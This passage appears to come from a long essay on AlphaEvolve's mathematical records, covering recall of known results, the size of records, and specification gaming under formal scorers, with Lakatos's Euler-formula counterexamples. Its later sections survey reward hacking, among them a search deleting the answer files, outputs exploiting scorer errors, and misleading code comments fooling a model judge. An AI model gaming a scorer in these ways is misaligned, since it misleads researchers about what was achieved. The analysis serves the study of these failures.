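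Davis also pointed out that the number of operations in the best theoretical methods grows like n^2.37. That comparison is a little harsh, since those methods are faster only for extremely large matrices, and people study small cases partly because applying them repeatedly could give a usable method. The 2026 version also improves on one standard measure of how rounding errors grow with matrix size. Dumas and colleagues reduced the exponent from 2.628 to 2.335, the lowest they know of for any method faster than the ordinary one. Their tests on random matrices broadly agreed with this.

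Davis also complained about selective reporting. DeepMind had described the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set records but not the 37 or more on which it didn't, and had said little about how much human effort and computing each result took. Georgiev and colleagues addressed much of this complaint in a later paper. They cover failures as well as successes, say that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and put the language-model cost of beating one simple record at a few dollars.

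### Results that a model may remember

A language model is trained on a large part of the mathematical literature, so it may reproduce a known answer instead of finding one. Georgiev and colleagues saw this when they tested AlphaEvolve on classical inequalities. One was the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which limits the size of a function's Fourier transform relative to the function itself. Mathematicians have proved that bell curves (Gaussians) come closest to the limit. In all ten versions of the problem that the researchers tried, AlphaEvolve proposed a Gaussian at once or after one or two rounds. In a special case of the Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequality, the best function is a power of 1/cosh x, and AlphaEvolve proposed the right form within two rounds.

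The researchers attribute this speed to the model recognising the formula. An ordinary optimisation program would have produced a list of numbers close to a bell curve, without naming the curve.

On the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, the model didn't seem to connect the scoring formula with the literature. The best possible constant is (11 + √61)/12, or about 1.5675, but AlphaEvolve's search reached only 1.5080. Hints based on an earlier paper helped it reach about 1.533 in generalizer mode. Memory may not fully explain the difference between these cases, because the best objects for this inequality are also less natural. Neither Gaussians nor simple step functions are optimal.

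Hiding the name of a problem doesn't reliably prevent recall. In the disguised problem about prime numbers, AlphaEvolve still identified the Möbius function, a standard tool in number theory, as important. Its four-dimensional Kakeya construction matched a published one outside a three-dimensional subspace, up to simple changes of variable. The researchers had not given it that paper and saw the match as a good example of AlphaEvolve finding deep structure. But the paper may have been in the model's training data, and we can't tell from the construction alone which explanation is right.

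A model that remembers a theorem but not its proof has an advantage, because knowing that a result is possible can help it find a construction. A Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In the plane over a field with q elements, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians knew how to build one with about q² − q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that q² − q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how, and it soon found constructions that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points and eventually matched the known size.

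If the system recalled a bound instead of finding it, the bound is still correct but is weaker evidence that the system can discover things. A value better than any in the literature is the best evidence against simple recall, but the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the literature search was. Kaporin's paper shows how easily researchers can miss a recent result in a specialist journal.

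### How much a record matters

Some of AlphaEvolve's records differ from the previous ones only in late decimal places. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which asks how little two complementary functions can overlap as one slides past the other, it lowered the upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. The lower bound is 0.379005, so AlphaEvolve closed about 0.15% of the gap. By the same measure, Davis calculated that raising the kissing number record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593 closed 0.36% of that problem's gap. He noted that mathematicians have at times been excited by much smaller gains.

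AlphaEvolve made gains of very different sizes on two versions of the arithmetic Kakeya problem. The first version asks how large the entropy of X − Y can be if X, Y and X + Y each have entropy at most 1. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random quantity is, and X and Y may depend on each other. Mathematicians had proved that the answer lies between 1.77898 and 1.8334, and AlphaEvolve improved the lower bound only in the eighth decimal place. The second version also requires X + 2Y to have entropy at most 1. There, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 1.61226 to 1.668, which closed about 40% of the gap to the known upper bound of 1.75.

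A problem about sums and differences shows what can happen after such a record. Let A and B be large finite sets of whole numbers, and suppose that A + B, the set of sums, is at most a constant times as large as A. The problem asks for the largest exponent C such that A − B, the set of differences, can still have about |A|^C members. Any finite set U of non-negative whole numbers that includes 0 gives a lower bound:

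C ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2 max U + 1).

The set U = {0, 1, 3} has six sums and seven differences, so C ≥ 1 + log(7/6)/log 7 ≈ 1.079. Mathematicians had used much larger sets to reach 1.14465. AlphaEvolve found a set of 2,003 numbers that gave 1.1479, then one of 54,265 numbers that gave 1.1584. Within six months of the announcement, other mathematicians had raised the bound to 1.173050 and then to 1.173077.

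AlphaEvolve raised the old record of 1.14465 by about 0.0138, and people later raised it by about another 0.0147. They used methods closer to those behind the old record, so the older approach had never been pushed to its limit. This suggests that the old record had survived because few people had worked on it, and that breaking it was weaker evidence of unusual ability than it first seemed. AlphaEvolve's contribution still had value, since the new record probably drew people back to the problem. Georgiev and colleagues themselves say that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find.

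AlphaEvolve beat another weak record when it was used to split N! into N factors while keeping the smallest factor as large as possible. For example, 4! = 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, so the smallest factor can be 2. AlphaEvolve beat an existing program for at least 20 values of N. Other researchers later calculated the exact optimum for those 20 values, and AlphaEvolve had reached it for 10. At N = 460, the smallest factor was 135 with the old program, 138 with AlphaEvolve and 141 with the exact method.

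A record deserves more weight if serious attempts to beat it have failed. After AlphaEvolve lowered one bound on autoconvolutions to 1.5032, the researcher Damek Davis tried a range of other optimisation methods and couldn't improve on it. It also helps to know how hard people had tried before the record was set.

### When a construction leads to a theorem

Size is a poor guide to how much mathematicians learn from a construction. AlphaEvolve's first Nikodym sets in three dimensions used complicated surfaces defined by high-degree equations. Deep Think had trouble analysing them. The researchers simplified the idea by hand, replacing the surfaces with lower-degree ones and adding a probabilistic argument. The result was a better construction in every fixed dimension d ≥ 3, with at most

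p^d − ((d − 2)/log 2 + 1 + o(1)) p^(d−1) log p

points, where p is a prime. This beat the best construction in the literature, and Tao, one of the researchers, gives the proof in a separate paper. AlphaEvolve's own sets were not optimal, so in this case the most useful output was not the final record.

The arithmetic Kakeya work went further from the original output. After the gain to 1.668, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for one program that could handle hundreds of versions of the problem. Plots of the random pairs (X, Y) it produced looked like bell curves on a grid. This suggested a general construction for the case where X, Y and X + Y have entropy at most 1 and the question is about X + (a/b)Y, for a fraction a/b in lowest terms other than 0 and 1. The researchers proved that the largest possible entropy lies between

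2 − c₂/log(2 + |a| + |b|) and 2 − c₁/log(2 + |a| + |b|)

for some positive constants c₁ < c₂. As the fraction gets more complicated, the answer therefore approaches the limit of 2, and the theorem gives the rate. AlphaEvolve's examples directly inspired the lower bound. The researchers guessed that a matching upper bound would hold and proved it with existing methods. Tao wrote a follow-up paper on this problem too.

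These results cover infinitely many cases, which no list of numerical records could do. Nobody knows whether Tao would have found them without AlphaEvolve, but in both problems the researchers could identify the feature of the output they used.

A human reader can also notice a simple step that the search missed. AlphaEvolve found new packings of 11 and 12 unit hexagons inside larger hexagons with side lengths of about 3.931 and 3.942, respectively. Johann Schellhorn analysed and refined them, and pointed out that AlphaEvolve had not made the final construction completely symmetric. This surprised the team, because a person would probably have tried symmetry early on.

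### Whether an unexplained record is a discovery

Bäuerle and colleagues describe a debate among mathematicians about constructions that nobody can interpret. A set of 54,265 integers proves a bound but does little to explain why the bound holds or suggest what to try next. Davis made a similar point about the kissing number. One of the methods that had reached 592 came from a study of geometric symmetries, which also gave new records in 10 and 14 dimensions. He thought that approach was more interesting than AlphaEvolve's and more likely to be fruitful. A growing table of unexplained records could take up mathematicians' attention without giving them the explanations they may want.

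A correct bound holds even if nobody can explain it, and other people can use it in proofs. Some of the best objects may also have no simple description, so accepting only simple answers could mean rejecting correct ones. Georgiev and colleagues think the lack of a simple description is one reason traditional methods struggled with the autoconvolution problem that led to the 50,000-step function.

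It seems right to count an unexplained record as a discovery of the bound, but to require some explanation before calling it a discovery about the problem. Researchers may find that explanation later. After AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm was published, Dumas and colleagues described its symmetries, a group of 64 transformations that only shuffle the 48 products among themselves. They used these symmetries to find the version without complex numbers. They still don't know why the algorithm has these symmetries.

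## What formal specifications change about specification gaming

Researchers were collecting examples of loopholes long before FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, mostly from simulated robots, video games and engineering design. Mathematical problems have exact definitions, which remove some kinds of failure but still leave loopholes for a search program to exploit, as AlphaEvolve's false records show.

### Definitions of specification gaming

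*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who evolve programs, robots and designs by computer. In many of them, candidates satisfied the fitness function, which does the same job as a scorer, without doing what the researchers intended. In one project, researchers evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program and tested whether its output was in order. The winning repair made the program return an empty list, which the tests counted as in order.

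*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 examples of specification gaming, which it defines as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the block.

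Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a mathematical definition. Let J₁(π) be the average reward that a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) its average under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A change of policy can raise one reward and lower the other. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. The robot then earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have those two clean. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the robot can't earn more for a result the owner likes less, even though the reward still ignores the kitchen.

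This standard is very hard to meet when policies can involve chance. Suppose policies A, B and C have true values 0, 1 and 10, and a substitute reward gives them 0, 9 and 10. Both put the three policies in the same order, but a policy that flips a coin between A and C averages 5 under both. It is therefore better than B by true value (5 against 1) and worse by the substitute (5 against 9). Skalse and colleagues prove that if all such mixtures are allowed, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. For any finite set of policies, some less trivial pairs of rewards meet the standard.

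*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy instead. In its traffic example, average speed is the proxy for short commutes, and a policy that maximises speed is hacking if it leaves commuters worse off than typical human driving does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. In mathematics, the natural base is the best published object. By that standard, the record polynomial on EinsteinArena is not a hack, even if the scorer slightly understated its peak, because its true value still beats the old record.

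*AI Finds A Way* divides the failures into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward itself is wrong, as with the red block. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment allows a shortcut. Lehman and colleagues describe a program that deleted the files containing the correct answers, so every candidate then got full marks on the tests. Among mathematical searches, the nine coins hanging over the edge of the tray belong to the first kind, and the list that redefined its own length belongs to the second.

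### Why a sound scorer can be hackable

A mathematical scorer can be hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition and still be safe to use. Suppose an object with true value 10 scores 5, and another with true value 7 scores 6. A search that moves from the first to the second raises the score and lowers the true value, so the scorer is hackable. But the scorer never gives an object more than its true value, so it is sound, and a score of 6 correctly shows that the maximum true value is at least 6.

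In this case, the researcher misses a better record but does not publish a false one. A reward like this would be worse for a robot trained on it, because the robot would act on the wrong ranking. Mathematicians only need the score to be a true bound, which is a much weaker requirement than getting every comparison right.

The coin-flip argument doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve's search mode either, because researchers publish one object rather than a random choice between two. It does apply in generalizer mode, where the scorer averages over problem sizes. Suppose one program achieves a true value of 1 at each of two sizes, while another achieves 0 and 10. If the scorer converts 0, 1 and 10 into 0, 9 and 10, the first program wins with an average score of 9 to the second's 5, although their true averages are 1 and 5.

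### The argument that nothing is left to game

The case for formal specifications rests on three premises:

1. The scorer computes the formal statement.
2. The formal statement captures the intended question.
3. A high score answers that question.

If all three premises are true, no program can score well without answering the question. The reasoning is valid, but each premise has failed in practice. AlphaEvolve found irregular functions that the scorer integrated incorrectly, so the scorer did not compute the statement. The statement of Erdős problem 124 lacked a hypothesis, so a correct proof of it left the harder 1996 version open. AlphaEvolve's sets modulo primes near 10^9 did have few sums and products, but that did not answer the question about all large primes.

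Exact checking establishes only the first premise. Suppose the researchers with the faulty sorting program had replaced their tests with a Lean proof that the output is in order for every possible input. The program that returns an empty list would pass. The specification also needed to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, which a proof of ordering does not establish.

The objectives in the older collections were already exact in this sense. A fitness function is a program, and the height of a block's bottom face is a definite number. Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolved lens system that met the problem's formal specifications and performed twice as well as two earlier families of designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

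Mathematics differs because the question is often exact. Few people could write down everything they want from a lens, but one sentence is enough to state the kissing number problem in full. The second premise is therefore usually safe for a well-studied problem, but much less so for one that somebody formulated last week or copied from an obscure paper.

The third premise depends on what people claim after the check. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) uses "claim drift" for moving from a claim the evidence supports to a stronger one it doesn't. According to Li, passing a formal check supports only the claim that a program or proof satisfies the stated constraints. Announcing an exponent below 3/2 based on AlphaEvolve's sets would have been claim drift.

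### Why mathematics is still a favourable setting

A defender of formal specifications can still argue that loopholes are easier to handle in mathematics than elsewhere. One reason is that misleading text doesn't affect a formal scorer, such as a program that compares distances between spheres. By contrast, *AI Finds A Way* describes a system called ACES in which a language model wrote programming puzzles and another model judged them. Misleading comments in the code led the judge to assess what the comments said instead of what the code did.

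Mathematicians can also check scores against proved limits. In other fields, researchers often have only a feeling that a result is too good. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect solutions almost at once. He had expected the problem to be hard, so he became suspicious and found that the programs were producing forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero. The triangle-density researchers, by contrast, knew from Razborov's theorem that their score was impossible.

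This advantage is smaller than it sounds because many limits are loose. In 11 dimensions, a faulty scorer could report 200 more touching spheres than the record without contradicting any theorem. Engineers also have limits, such as the conservation of energy.

A stronger safeguard is that anyone can recheck a mathematical object, although this is no help if the statement itself is wrong.

Mistakes in mathematical search are also easy to undo. *AI Finds A Way* recounts an experiment in which a learned controller kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the researchers never to use that strategy again. By contrast, a false sphere packing breaks nothing, and the researchers can repair the scorer and run the search again. This mainly takes computing, though the amount can be substantial.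 Bäuerle and colleagues say a full AlphaEvolve experiment may need thousands of language-model calls over several days.

The most important advantage of a formal specification is that a repair to a scorer can come with a proof that it works. Without a proof, researchers may replace one loophole with another. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump. When he scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest had risen, and got creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over and swung the foot of the pole into the air. In the triangle-density experiment, by contrast, the researchers could prove that the repaired scorer's curve never falls below the true one.

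A proof that a scorer is sound becomes more valuable as search improves. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss, so better algorithms need more accurate specifications. A sound scorer avoids this problem because its guarantee covers every object, including those only a very powerful search could find. Nobody can give a similar proof that a statement matches what people meant, so stronger search still makes a faulty statement more dangerous.

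### Separating the object from the program

Rechecking is easy largely because researchers can discard the program and keep the object it produced. *AI Finds A Way* reports Alexander Novikov's view that asking a language model for code and running that code to score it seems particularly prone to reward hacking. He thought this was probably riskier than evolving a more restricted kind of object, because code can interfere with the system that runs it. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use code despite this risk because it makes the search more powerful. When the result is a list of points, researchers can remove the risk afterwards by checking the list separately.

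This isn't possible with Krcah's creatures. A jump happens only inside the simulator, so a researcher who wants to check it needs another simulator or a real robot. It also isn't possible with rules that pack bins or guess functions, because those rules have to work on future cases.

A formal proof can let anyone check a result without running the program that produced it, just as they can check a list of points. The Lean proof did this for AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya sets. When a program has no such proof, we have to rely on its tests.

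The other advantages depend less on separation. Researchers can use a proved limit to identify an impossible score, whatever produced it, and they can repair and rerun a scorer in either mode.

Separation also does not correct a faulty statement. The design for the 20-metre lens was a separate object, and anyone could have recomputed its optical performance and confirmed that it was excellent by the stated measure.

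### Whether the line is fixed beforehand

Krakovna and colleagues place loopholes and welcome surprises on a single spectrum, from the flipped block to Move 37, the strange but winning move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. They write that we have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. If an experiment is only meant to test whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given reward, an exploit is a sign of success.

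This is too pessimistic for a fixed mathematical statement. Once the set X of permitted objects and the quantity f are defined, whether an object belongs to X and what value f takes on it are matters of fact. Researchers may be unsure of the answers, but their wishes don't affect them.

A physics case in *AI Finds A Way* shows the difference between a rule and an expectation. In 2014, Mario Krenn wrote a program to design quantum optics experiments on a simulator. He gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions (roughly, with three possible matching colours). He assumed the maximum was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the program found a design with 10.

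That looked like a bug, but after several days of discussion with his doctoral adviser, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he hadn't known about. The design broke none of the simulator's rules, which had determined all along what counted as a loophole. The limit of nine had come only from Krenn's own mistaken reasoning.

An unexpected object may satisfy every written condition of a problem and still not be what people had in mind. They then have to decide whether to revise the conditions to exclude it or change their view of the problem.

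### Counterexamples to Euler's formula

The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined this kind of decision in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a classroom dialogue based on the history of Euler's formula. According to the formula, V − E + F = 2 for any polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces. The pupils find solids with flat faces for which it fails.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
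| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame with bevelled faces | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

One reaction is to narrow the definition so that it excludes the counterexample. If a polyhedron must have a single connected surface, the hollow cube no longer counts, because its inner and outer surfaces are separate. The picture frame has a connected surface, so excluding it takes another restriction. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". It saves the formula, but each new definition does little except exclude the latest counterexample.

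Another reaction is to restrict the formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The formula is true for them, but the restriction excludes too many other solids for which it also holds. An L-shaped block is not convex, but it has 12 corners, 18 edges and 8 faces, and 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

The teacher in the dialogue prefers to find out which step of the proof fails. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. That works for the cube and the L-shaped block, but not for the hollow cube or the picture frame. The pupils can therefore make it a condition of the theorem that this step works. They also need to require that no face has a hole in it. The revised theorem still covers the L-shaped block and explains why the other two solids fail.

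Mathematicians later found that V − E + F = 2 − 2g for a connected surface with g tunnels, again provided that no face has a hole. The picture frame has one tunnel, so V − E + F is 0. The hollow cube has two surfaces that contribute 2 each, so the total is 4.

The hollow cube can therefore be seen as either a loophole in the word "polyhedron" or a discovery about polyhedra. Its numbers are the same either way. It became informative because some mathematicians asked why it broke the formula instead of only looking for a definition that would exclude it.

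### Goals that change during a search

In a study by Bäuerle and colleagues, the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve also changed their goals as results came in. Bäuerle and colleagues call this "intentmaking", which means discovering and refining a problem's specification by working with the system. They argue that people doing open-ended research often can't fully state their objective until they have seen some results.

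Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish two activities that go on at once. The mathematician learns about the problem ("domain experimentation") and also learns how AlphaEvolve behaves and corrects for it ("instrument experimentation"), much as a laboratory scientist calibrates a microscope. They don't say how often the participants did each.

Switching to exact arithmetic or adding a score for near misses changes the scorer but not X or f, so the problem stays the same. Requiring the coins to stay inside the tray changes X and so creates a different formal problem, even if that is the problem people wanted all along.

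Lakatos's pupils had a proof, and the step that failed showed them what to revise. Most AlphaEvolve users lack this advantage because a search usually returns an object and a score without an argument. Sometimes the object itself shows what to revise, as when the polynomials in the de Bruin–Sharma problem led the researchers to the condition they had overlooked.

Even a useless object may help improve the problem statement. Lehman and colleagues note that fitness functions often leave out things experts know but never thought to write down, and that absurd results can make this knowledge explicit. For example, no lens designer would have listed "less than 20 metres thick" as a requirement before seeing the design that violated it.

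### Preventing researchers from renaming failures

If researchers may revise the question after seeing the answer, they can turn any failure into a success. Somebody whose program fits nine coins into a tray that holds four could say that the real question was about points in a square. Researchers could also dismiss an unwelcome result as a loophole by adding a condition that rules it out. This is a serious objection to allowing revisions, because the people who choose the revision usually want a particular outcome.

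Researchers can guard against this by keeping the original question on record. Li recommends stating each supported claim together with the stronger claim that remains unsupported. Here the researchers would say that nine points at least 1/2 apart fit in a square of side 1, but that this does not show that nine coins fit in the tray. They may still find the revised question interesting, but they can't present its answer as progress on the original.

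A revised question also needs a new baseline. Four was the record for coins, so beating it with points doesn't show progress. Anyone who tries to place the points will soon think of a three-by-three grid, so reaching nine is not an achievement. If nobody has worked on the revised problem before, researchers should at least compare the result with what a simple method finds in an afternoon.

A rule for excluding objects should not depend on their scores. "Coins must stay inside the tray" applies equally to good and bad arrangements, and people could have agreed to it before the search. The rule from the cloud-scheduling task, "Ignore anything above 0.015", excludes results only because they score well.

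A useful revision should also make predictions about cases that played no part in it. The formula 2 − 2g explains the picture frame, but it also predicts that a frame with two openings will give −2, which anyone can check by counting. A definition written only to exclude the picture frame makes no such prediction. In an automated search, the closest equivalent is to keep the revised statement unchanged, run the search again and see whether it leads to anything beyond the object that prompted the change. The statement has to stay unchanged because no result can count against it if the researchers revise it after every run.

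These tests can show that a revision merely hides a failure, but they can't always identify a single correct revision. A geometer who studies convex solids can reasonably keep Euler's original formula for them, while a topologist who studies surfaces with tunnels will want the general one. Both theorems are true, but only the topologist needs one that covers the hollow cube.
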